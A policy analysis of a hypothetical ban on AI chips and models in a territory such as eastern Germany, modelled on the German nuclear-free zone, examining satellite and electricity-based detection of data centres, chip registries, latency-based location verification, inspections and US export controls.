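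The exception for inference also rests on the assumption that running models is safer than training them. Barnett argues that this holds only until somebody trains a model that could cause a catastrophe or automate much of AI research. After that, governments would need to control inference as well, but paragraph 2 would exempt it, so they would have to rely on the list in paragraph 4.

Suppose a company keeps an encrypted backup of a listed model at a storage site in the Area, with no AI chips nearby and the decryption key abroad. A warhead in a bunker is stationed there even if no aircraft can carry it, and by the same logic paragraph 4 forbids the backup. Yet storage services often copy customers' files between sites automatically, so the company might break the rule without knowing it. An exception for files whose key is elsewhere would be of little use, since anyone with the key can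 send it in a second. It would probably be better to ban running listed models but not storing them, because the host could hardly enforce a ban on storage.

The ban would cover an embassy's servers, because embassy grounds remain part of the host's territory. But diplomatic law forbids the host's officials to enter without the ambassador's consent. The limit would allow two ordinary eight-chip servers, but a large compound could hold several times the permitted number, since Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 100 H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre shipping container. The parties could agree in advance to declare any clusters in their own embassies. If a state outside the agreement kept a prohibited cluster in its embassy, the host could do little more than protest or expel diplomats.

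### Does the nuclear comparison mislead?

Some of these cases are awkward because model weights can be copied. As far as anyone knows, no warheads stayed behind when the last Russian troops left Germany in 1994. But a company could remove every chip from a territory and still leave a copy of its model there. Barnett thinks that once others know a model exists, its owner may be unable to prove that every copy is gone, even if it is.

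AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, points to two other differences. One is that AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear technology's most important use in world politics is the bomb, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. Eastern Germany gave up warheads without losing anything its economy needed, but a host that gave up chips would face steady pressure at home for exemptions.

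The commentary's other point is that even an old, crude nuclear bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This is a serious problem for any AI threshold. A model trained with 0.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be lawful in the Area and one trained with 1.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> would not, though users might not notice a difference. Governments can defend a limit of zero warheads on principle, but they would have to keep bargaining over a compute limit.

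The critics mainly object that AI has no input like plutonium or enriched uranium that a few states can withhold from everyone else. They accept that chips come closest, but point to large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and expect Chinese manufacturers to catch up eventually. If open models are good enough for most commercial, criminal and military purposes, controlling the most advanced chips will achieve even less. The critics prefer bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets common standards for a technology that many countries use.

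MIRI responds to doubts about agreements that only some countries join by emphasising how few firms can make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures nearly all the processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features, and three firms dominate the specialised memory. Chips also wear out and become obsolete, so a country without new supplies would slowly lose its stock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) agrees that this concentration makes chips similar to nuclear material, but notes that chips give off no radiation for border guards to detect.

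The critics are right about model weights and degrees of capability, so a clause like paragraph 4 will always be weak. Their case against controlling chips is weaker against a territorial ban than against a worldwide one. Smuggling in a few hundred chips would break a territorial ban, but it would not create a major training centre. A territorial ban also does not require China or anyone else to remain behind forever.

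*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that the comparison can be useful even if AI and nuclear technology aren't closely alike, partly because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. The German ban bound the nuclear powers as well as the host, and that part does carry over to AI. A host that bans chips would similarly need promises from the states whose companies supply them.

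Those states include the United States, the Netherlands and South Korea, but also Taiwan, which could not easily sign because most governments do not recognise it. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite Taiwan's admission of IAEA inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the agency and the United States, although Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

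## Could outsiders find AI data centres that nobody declared?

AI chips in use are easier to detect than stored warheads in one respect, because they use electricity and give off heat. In Germany, satellites could photograph a bunker but not its contents, whereas they can photograph the cooling equipment that a large data centre needs. Outsiders would therefore have a good chance of finding an undeclared site with 10,000 or more H100-equivalents. They would probably miss one with 1,000, although it could exceed a training limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP within a month.

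*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines ten ways to detect forbidden data centres and training runs, grouped by the access they require. The first group, national technical means, needs little or no help from the suspected country. A ban copied from Article 5 would depend mainly on these methods, since it would give outsiders no right to enter.

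### What gives a data centre away

Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research group finds and measures AI data centres for a public database. Its analysts tell them apart from warehouses and factories by a combination of three features: cooling units with large fans on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup diesel generators beside the building, and a substation connecting the site to the grid.

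Free images from the Sentinel-2 satellite are coarse, but they are frequent enough to also show when someone clears land and puts up buildings. The analysts then buy sharper commercial images, on which they can count the fans and sometimes tell that they are turning. In Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA*, they concluded from coloured smears over the fans that one building at a Virginia site was already in use.

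Counting a data centre's cooling fans gives a rough idea of how much computing equipment is inside. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, the analysts found seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit document gave almost exactly the same figure. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size.

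*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests adding infrared images, because a busy data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. It also warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI chips from ordinary servers, and cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of data centres' power went to work other than AI. A satellite image can therefore give a government a reason to ask about a building, but it can't prove that the building breaks a ban on AI chips.

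Data centres also leave a paper trail. In the United States, owners normally need air quality permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often include an address and blueprints. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism* lists other traces, such as server imports, requests for grid connections, shell companies that lease sites, and job advertisements.

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of a big data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. At that rate, a 10 MW site would cost about $380 million and a 1 MW site $38 million. Many companies could afford the 1 MW site, but they would struggle to keep the spending out of their accounts.

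### How well searches have worked so far

In 2025 the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every facility in the sample above 10 MW but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW.

Four sites are a small sample, and a program that recognised half of all such sites would still miss four in a row about once in 16 tries. The four misses leave the range between 3.2 and 10 MW untested. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure rests on a single study and that intelligence agencies may do better. Searching a whole territory is also harder than judging a set of sample images. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of ordinary buildings, it would raise 5,000 false alarms in a territory with 500,000 of them.

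Some sites above 10 MW could escape detection too. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI reports that it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as operators pack more power into each building.

Epoch AI's database is a broader test, because its analysts combine images with every public source they can find. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it located facilities holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. That total must be in H100-equivalents, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's holdings at the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the world's stock. The database has grown quickly, and on 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it covered 46 per cent of global AI computing capacity (90 per cent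 confidence interval 30 to 79 per cent).

Neither percentage measures how well anyone can find a hidden site. Epoch AI gives priority to large, recent data centres, most of them American, so it has not looked very hard for the rest. The 96 sites it lists average 157 MW of computing equipment, more than 15 times the size at which Clymer's program began to fail.

The analysts also relied on information that a violator would try to hide. They usually start from a company announcement, a news report or another database. They first learned of Amazon data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times, then recognised the buildings in satellite images by their resemblance to an Amazon site in Indiana. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) likewise used aerial and satellite images to check addresses its researchers already had, and warns that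 the images can be too old to show new buildings.

Tracking chip sales covers more chips but reveals less about where they are. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could identify many of these owners. That would leave about a million H100-equivalents unaccounted for, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

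The limit is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides total sales among companies using their accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, so a "traced" chip has an estimated owner but not necessarily a known location. A known owner could put some of its chips in an undeclared site. Chips may also take months to start operating after they are sold. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that only 16 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were operating by then. A forbidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be 0.005 per cent of the total sold, far too small to detect from these estimates.

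### Why smaller sites are harder to find

A physical explanation makes Clymer's result more credible than the four missed sites alone would. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centres use the same cooling equipment as hospitals and hotels.

| Size of site | Power | Cooling visible from above | What it could be mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | About 10 MW | Tall cooling towers on the ground, or large water-cooled chillers | Another data centre, a cryptocurrency mine or a factory |
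| 1,000 H100-equivalents | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers on a roof or a concrete pad | A hospital, hotel, supermarket or medium-sized office building |
| 100 H100-equivalents | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Almost any commercial building |

The largest of these sites needs a building of about 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only 3 per cent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of tall ones beside such a small building would be unusual. The smallest site fits in a container and needs only the kind of cooling units found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

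Searching for smaller sites also means checking more candidates. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that the world has 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. These figures assume that owners do nothing to hide their sites. If owners did conceal them, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### How much training fits into a small site

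Whether it matters that small sites escape notice depends on what they can do. The time a training run takes is

days = *C* / (*N* × *R* × 86,400),

where *C* is the total number of operations, *N* the number of chips and *R* the useful operations each chip performs per second. With H100s again running at 40 per cent of their peak of 10<sup>15</sup>, *R* is 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>, and 1,000 chips reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, the strictest of the proposed limits, in 29 days. Ten thousand reach 10<sup>25</sup> in the same time.

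An H100 draws up to 700 watts, but servers, networks and cooling bring the total to 1.2 to 1.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the figures in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. The first site would therefore draw slightly more than 1 MW, well below the size that satellites can reliably detect, and the second would draw 12 or 13 MW, just above it.

The speed is the least certain of these assumptions. The peak of 10<sup>15</sup> applies to calculations with 16-bit numbers. According to Epoch AI, most of the largest training runs now use 8-bit numbers, for which the H100's peak is almost twice as high. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 chips would need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, which implies an even higher speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> useful operations per second per chip.

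| Useful operations per second per H100 | 100 chips reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> (poorly run cluster) | 19 months | 58 days | 6 days |
| 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> (40 per cent of 16-bit peak) | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 8 × 10<sup>14</sup> (40 per cent of 8-bit peak) | 4.8 months | 14 days | 1.4 days |
| 10<sup>15</sup> (Scher and colleagues) | 3.8 months | 12 days | 1.2 days |

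A site with 1,000 chips exceeds the limit within two months at every speed shown. At all but the slowest speed, an owner could exceed it within a year with 100 chips in a container.

Satellites alone could not enforce the limits proposed by Scher and colleagues or by Al Ramiah and colleagues. A site just under 10 MW could run about 8,000 H100s, which could perform roughly 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year at a mid-range speed of 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. That is a hundred times the first limit and ten times the second. The limit of 10<sup>27</sup> in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human* is more promising, because reaching it in a year would take about 80,000 H100s and 100 MW.

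Even that advantage is shrinking as chips become more efficient. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the site's computing equipment uses 237 MW for 199,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2 kW each. It projects 395 MW for 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that efficiency, and with another 20 per cent for cooling and other overheads, 10,000 H100-equivalents would draw only about 5 MW. A 10 MW site could hold about 19,000 and, using 8-bit numbers, perform almost 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a year.

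A large new site takes months or years to build, which gives analysts many chances to notice it before any training starts. A 1 MW cluster might go into an existing building and finish training in a few weeks. Closing it after that would not undo the training, whereas removing a warhead discovered late would still restore the eastern German zone.

### With the host state's help

Electricity records would be the most useful thing a willing host could provide. AI chips that run day and night draw a high, steady amount of power, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Scher and colleagues consider electricity data less sensitive than other intelligence and therefore easier to share with an international body. If the records showed an unusually high load, officials could visit the building.

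A flat 10 MW load could come from an AI data centre, but also from a chemical plant, a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, some as large as 500 MW. A flat 1 MW load could also come from a large hospital, a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. Officials in a single territory already know where most hospitals and warehouses are, so they could rule these out and visit the remaining sites. This makes a 1 MW data centre much easier to find with the host's help than from space.

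Monitoring electricity use would not reveal a cluster at the model clause's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. Such a cluster draws about 20 kilowatts, far less than a supermarket, so no electricity company could pick it out. A host that wanted to enforce such a low limit would have to rely on sales records, tips and spot checks.

Outsiders would also need a way to check what the host told them. Images and electricity records are useful together because each can reveal a site that the other misses. Electricity records may show that an ordinary-looking building uses an extraordinary amount of power, and images may show the cooling towers of a data centre that is missing from the records. A host that left a large site out of its records would risk another government having photographed it.

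The host government would be most helpful when the suspect was a private company acting against the government's wishes. It could compare building permits, customs declarations and tax records, and order the company to give access to the site. If the government was responsible for the site, or quietly approved of it, outsiders could expect little help of this kind.

### Without the host state's help

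A government can use satellites without anyone's permission, but it needs access to the host country's airspace to fly aircraft or drones over a suspected site. Aerial pictures are sharper than satellite images and show buildings from the side, though they reveal only the outside. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are no use for searching a whole country. Intercepting communications is of limited use because the heaviest data traffic in a training run stays inside the data centre.

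Intelligence agencies can also recruit informants and follow payments. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of their six ways to verify an agreement. Its great advantage is that one state may be able to use it alone, but other countries cannot easily check the results. A government that learned of a data centre from a spy might be unable to convince other governments without exposing the spy.

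Whistleblowers can reveal what images don't show, such as a forbidden cluster inside a data centre that the owner has declared for other work. Baker and colleagues regard whistleblower programmes as relatively simple and ready to use. Staff could report a narrow range of violations confidentially, and would receive protection and perhaps a reward. Investigators could also interview staff and look for contradictions between their accounts.

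The chance of a report depends heavily on how many people know. If each of *n* people has an independent chance *q* of reporting a violation within a year, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If *q*, the chance that any one person reports the site, were 2 per cent (an invented figure), the chance of at least one report would be 33 per cent with 20 people and 98 per cent with 200. This calculation assumes that people act independently, but real staff would not, since an owner with something to hide would choose loyal people and watch them. Baker and colleagues are unsure how effective whistleblowing would be for the same reason. They also doubt that checks relying on staff would work for small-scale uses of AI, which need few people.

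A territorial ban makes this problem worse. The engineers who train a model can work from another country, so the site may need only guards and a few technicians, who might not know what the chips are doing. But some of the people who do know would live outside the host's control, where a foreign government could protect them if the host punished informants. A closed state might keep an AI violation secret for as long as East Germany hid its SS-23 missiles.

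*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that governments should watch data centre construction but rely more on tracking chips, for example with a registry that begins at the factory. One reason it gives is that developers are learning to train one model across several distant sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could replace one site with 100,000, and each would draw about 6 MW instead of 130 MW.

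## Can registered chips be shown to be outside a forbidden territory?

If governments could track every AI chip from the factory onwards, they could show that a territory had none by showing that every chip was somewhere else, and they would have little need to search for hidden buildings. Current methods can often confirm that a registered chip is in a permitted country if it is switched on and well away from the border, but they do not work for unregistered chips.

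### A worldwide registry for a local ban

Verifying a territorial ban on chips requires showing that the area contains no forbidden chips. Location verification checks only where a known chip is. To use it to verify a ban, a government would have to check nearly every chip that could have entered the area, and the result would depend on how complete and accurate its list of those chips was.

Companies had bought roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. A registry that covered 99 per cent of them would miss 200,000, and one that covered 99.99 per cent would miss 2,000. Since 1,000 H100s can reach the strictest proposed training limit in about a month, even the better registry would miss enough chips for two clusters of that size. A registry would still be useful, because most of the missing chips would never come near the territory, but it could only limit the size of a hidden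 cluster and could not rule one out.

The eastern German zone covers less than a thousandth of the world's land, but proving from a registry that it held no AI chips would require checking chips as far away as Texas and Singapore. A government could save effort by tracking only chips sold to the host state, its neighbours and known smuggling centres, though it would miss chips that arrived by an unexpected route.

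Registration at the factory is the easiest part, because Nvidia and TSMC dominate the industry. AMD also sells AI chips, and Google and Amazon design their own, so a handful of designers could register most new chips. The factories' output would provide a check on their figures. Google already tracks the location of its chips for security reasons, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Chinese makers such as Huawei would also have to take part, since their chips would break a territorial ban too.

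Chips become harder to track after the first sale. According to Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, some customers buy directly from Nvidia, some from server builders such as Dell and Lenovo, and others from resellers supplied by a few large distributors. The resellers are small, numerous and spread around the world. Avellar and Grunewald consider it unfeasible to follow every chip's paperwork through this network, and some of the documents could be forged. A registry that recorded only the first buyer would soon be out of date.

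A registry also has to include chips already in use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends first locating the chips through owners' reports and inspections, then monitoring them. For a territorial ban, that would require an inventory of chips in many countries that had no other part in the agreement.

### How a reply limits the distance

The obvious way to locate a chip is GPS, but it is easy to fake. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, cites researchers who did so with about $200 of equipment. GPS signals may also fail to reach a chip inside a data centre. The study prefers a method based on how quickly a chip can answer a message:

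1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server checks the signature to confirm which registered chip replied.
4. The server converts the time taken into a maximum distance.

The random number stops an owner from preparing the reply in advance. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond (ms). The signal has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows a distance of at most 100 km:

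*D* ≤ 100 × *t*,

where *D* is the distance in kilometres and *t* the round-trip time in milliseconds. If the reply takes 3 ms, the chip is no more than 300 km away.

A fast reply proves that the chip is near the server, but a slow one proves almost nothing, because the chip could be far away or nearby on a congested network. Internet traffic also often takes long detours. In IAPS's data, a message from Seoul to Shanghai and back took about 356 ms, slightly longer than a round trip to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far from Seoul.

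IAPS illustrates the method with a chip that a Japanese company has registered in Tokyo. The nearest server is in Osaka, and the signal takes 4.665 ms each way. The chip must therefore be within 933 km of Osaka, so it is implausible that the chip is in China. If the company had secretly resold the chip to a buyer in Shanghai, the signal would take 24.24 ms each way, which would show only that the chip was within 4,848 km of Osaka. That radius covers both Japan and much of China, so the slow reply would be a reason to investigate but would not prove smuggling.

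### Berlin and the Polish border

Suppose AI chips were banned in the eastern German zone and a company had registered a chip at a data centre in western Poland. Central Berlin is about 60 km from the nearest point on the Polish border. If a server in central Berlin received the chip's reply less than 0.6 ms after sending it a query, the chip would have to be on the German side of the border, and its registered location would be false.

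But a company hiding a chip in Berlin could delay the chip's reply by a few milliseconds, and the response time would then be consistent with the chip being on either side of the border. A server in Berlin can therefore expose a hidden chip if its owner neglects to add the delay, but it can't prove that an honest owner's chip is outside the territory.

A server can show that a chip is outside the zone only if the server is outside it too. Poznań, in western Poland, is about 150 km from the nearest point on the German border. If a chip replied to a server there within 1.5 ms, that would prove the chip was in Poland. A reply from Berlin, about 240 km away, would take at least 2.4 ms through fibre, and the company could delay the reply but not make it arrive sooner. The sensible rule is to require owners to prove that their chips are outside the zone, and to investigate any chip that replies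 too slowly. IAPS recommends fixed time limits of this kind.

Honest owners would sometimes fail the test, because real connections are slower than the theoretical limit. The 933 km in IAPS's example was more than twice the true distance between Tokyo and Osaka, which is about 400 km. If connections in Poland were similarly indirect, the server in Poznań could clear only chips within about 65 km of it. A data centre in Zielona Góra, roughly 110 km away, would need a closer server or a more direct cable.

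Several servers can settle cases that one cannot. Treat the border as a straight line running north to south, and place two servers 240 km apart, each 100 km inside Poland. A chip between them answers both in 1.5 ms, which puts it within 150 km of each server. Either result alone would allow the chip to be up to 50 km inside Germany. Together they rule this out, because the chip must be where the two circles overlap. The overlap extends

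√(150² − 120²) = 90 km

west of the line between the servers, so it stops 10 km short of the border.

No arrangement of servers could show that a chip in Słubice, a Polish town just across the river from Frankfurt an der Oder, is outside the forbidden territory. Moving a chip 500 metres changes a signal's round-trip time by only 0.005 ms, less than the ordinary variation in a network. The parties could instead require inspections of large clusters within perhaps 30 km of the border.

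Published estimates of accuracy differ, partly because they assume different numbers of servers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which supports a bill to require location checks, gives a median error of about 60 miles (97 km) with a dozen or more servers and describes this as enough to identify the country with near-perfect accuracy. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports a Georgetown University estimate of about 20 miles (32 km) at best. IAPS cites a method with a median error of less than 10 km where servers are plentiful. An error of 97 km is small enough to tell Tokyo from Shanghai but larger than the distance from Berlin to Poland.

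The servers are cheap. IAPS thinks that several dozen could cover the world well enough to check that chips are outside China and a few other countries, and tentatively estimates that each would cost $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald give a higher figure of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for a network, plus less than $1 million to develop the software. Even that is small compared with the profits of the large chip makers. A ban on a small territory would need extra servers all around its border.

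### How an owner could fake a location

Much of the research on deceiving these systems concerns methods that estimate a chip's position from typical delays. IAPS cites one experiment in which added delays moved the apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Such delays would not defeat the rule in the Polish example, because a slower reply never makes a chip look closer to Poznań.

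An owner could also rent a private fibre line, which avoids congestion and detours. IAPS estimates that a private line from Gdańsk in Poland to the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, about 100 km away, would cost between $7,800 and $117,000 a month. Using one could produce a false result in a system based on ordinary internet delays. The limit of 100 km per millisecond would still hold, since light travels no faster in a private cable.

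Radio and laser links are a greater threat because their signals travel at nearly 300,000 km per second. The safe limit would then be 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time, and the server in Poznań would have to receive a reply within 1 ms. But based on trials with real connections, IAPS suspects that honest owners might fail such a test more than half the time.

The most serious weakness is the secret key. If someone extracted it from a chip in Berlin, a computer in Poznań could sign replies on the chip's behalf, and the measurements would show the location of the computer instead of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also treats the protection of this key as the main security problem. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by small physical differences in its hardware instead. Their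 method identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in small-scale tests. They would still have to show that it works across millions of chips and against an owner who tries to imitate a registered chip.

The method also does not work on a chip that is switched off, in transit or in a warehouse. A hidden cluster could train a model without any outside connection, so its chips would stop replying. Some chips also stop replying because they have broken. If a registry deleted every chip that stopped replying, smugglers could report a chip as broken and move it into the territory. Owners should therefore have to produce each such chip or prove that it was destroyed, as some draft AI treaties require.

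IAPS expects location verification to deter most companies, because they have a lot to lose if they are caught cheating. It does not expect the method to stop a government with money, engineers and little fear of discovery, though it would make cheating more expensive. The method therefore seems better suited to a ban that the host state wants to enforce against smugglers than to one that the host itself intends to break.

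### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

If a reply is missing or doubtful, someone has to inspect the chip. Avellar and Grunewald compare several inspection methods that the United States could introduce for its export controls within about a year.

| Method | Maturity | Effectiveness | Access needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies | New | High | Not invasive | Software and a server network |
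| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive | Travel and trained staff |
| Remote video from fixed cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only | Secure cameras |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive | Time of auditors and local staff |
| Random return requests | New | High | Relatively invasive | Shipping, secure storage and trained staff |
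| Checks on export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive | Staff time, some of which software could replace |

The two new methods have high ratings, but nobody uses either to enforce export controls yet, so the ratings depend on judgement about how they would perform. On-site inspection has a much longer record.

In an on-site inspection, the owner first provides a list of serial numbers and a plan of the racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of the chips. They do not have to see every chip to discover a large diversion. If a fraction *f* of the chips is missing and the inspectors ask to see *n* of them, the chance of finding a gap is about

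1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

Suppose an owner of 2,000 chips has secretly moved 100 of them, or 5 per cent. A random sample of 59 chips has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip. If the owner has moved only ten, the chance falls to 26 per cent.

An inspection is reliable only if what the inspectors see is genuine. American prosecutors alleged in a 2026 indictment that smugglers linked to the server maker Super Micro had deceived inspectors with non-working replicas of servers already sent to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check that machines work and look for tampered labels. A powered-on chip could also sign a message with its secret key, which is much harder to copy than a label.

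Video is cheaper, and the IAEA already uses tamper-resistant cameras to watch nuclear material. Each fixed camera should be in view of another that would record any interference. In a directed tour, an employee carries the camera and follows the auditor's instructions, such as to open a particular server or hold up a code. Unexpected instructions make it harder to substitute an old recording, but software can now generate convincing video in real time. Avellar and Grunewald would therefore add secure timestamps and location data, and send inspectors if anything looked suspicious.

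Random return requests avoid both travel and video. Authorities choose serial numbers from a registry and give owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office, where staff check the chips and return them. The short deadline makes it hard to bring a chip back from another country in time.

Avellar and Grunewald expect this to be only a small burden, because data centres replace faulty chips anyway. They cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips in which about 0.45 per cent needed physical replacement each year, or nine in 2,000. But nine requests would have only a 37 per cent chance of exposing the owner who had moved 5 per cent of the stock. A 95 per cent chance would require 59 requests, which would mean removing more than six times as many chips as normally fail in a year. The method is better suited to detecting large diversions. If half the chips were missing,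 five requests would have a 97 per cent chance of exposing the owner.

Requiring owners to deliver a chip outside the zone within 48 hours of a request would be a poor way to enforce a ban in eastern Germany. A van can drive from Berlin to the Polish border in less than two hours without a customs check. An owner could keep a chip in the zone, receive a request, and deliver the chip in Poland the same day. A 48-hour deadline works when the forbidden country is distant or has controlled borders, but eastern Germany is a small territory inside a single market.

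Avellar and Grunewald suggest using timed replies routinely, video periodically and visits for high-risk cases. They warn against relying only on inspections of declared sites, a practice that contributed to the IAEA's failure to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme before 1991. Combining the methods makes it harder to cheat with a registered chip, but they would still miss an undeclared site full of unregistered ones.

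### American limits on chips in China

American export controls are the nearest working example of a territorial limit on AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, using performance thresholds to decide which ones need a licence. It has allowed some sales of Nvidia's older H200 chip, case by case, but not of the newer Blackwell generation.

Because China has not agreed to these limits, American officials can ask to visit an approved buyer in Malaysia or Singapore but cannot search data centres in China for smuggled chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that the controls rely on officials being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and detect diversion through other countries, but do not themselves provide a way to do either.

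Smuggling has continued. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that computers containing the company's chips are reaching China illegally (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for it in 2027, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still be too little.

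A host state that consented to a territorial ban could admit inspectors to the forbidden area, check imports and punish smugglers under its own law. The parties would then depend less on a complete worldwide registry, because they could also search the area for unregistered chips. A host that copied Article 5 and admitted no inspectors would lose most of this advantage.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips will have to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them verify the chips' identity and location for American audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each is worth several H100-equivalents, that is at most a few per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025.

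The announcement gave no starting date. According to Voltgrid News, the tool's secure identification works only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips. The tool would not cover older H100s unless Nvidia found another method. It also cannot show who is using a chip from abroad, which separate American rules on remote access now address.

### The Chip Security Act

A bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would make some form of checking compulsory. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026. Its supporters then sought to add it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century.

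By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed their own version of the defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include the Chip Security Act and two related bills on chip and equipment sales in the defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed, as Faisal reported, and congressional leaders expected to publish the combined text within days. On 6 December 2026 the Act was still a proposal, and neither chamber had passed the final defence bill.

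The Act may not require timed replies. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) quotes the version that the House committee approved. This version would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports, and it lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one acceptable kind. The department could therefore choose audits and leave the chips unchanged. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise visits, so a site's owner might have time to move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrived. The objection is sound, although the department could still make the visits unannounced.

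Another gap is enforcement. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the bill did not specify what would happen to users who sent false location signals. The draft also postponed stronger measures, such as slowing down a suspicious chip, until after a study. Under such a law, the government might learn that a chip had probably moved but have no quick way to disable it.

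Industry and lawmakers also disagree about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's staff had been much more confident in private. He recalled their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

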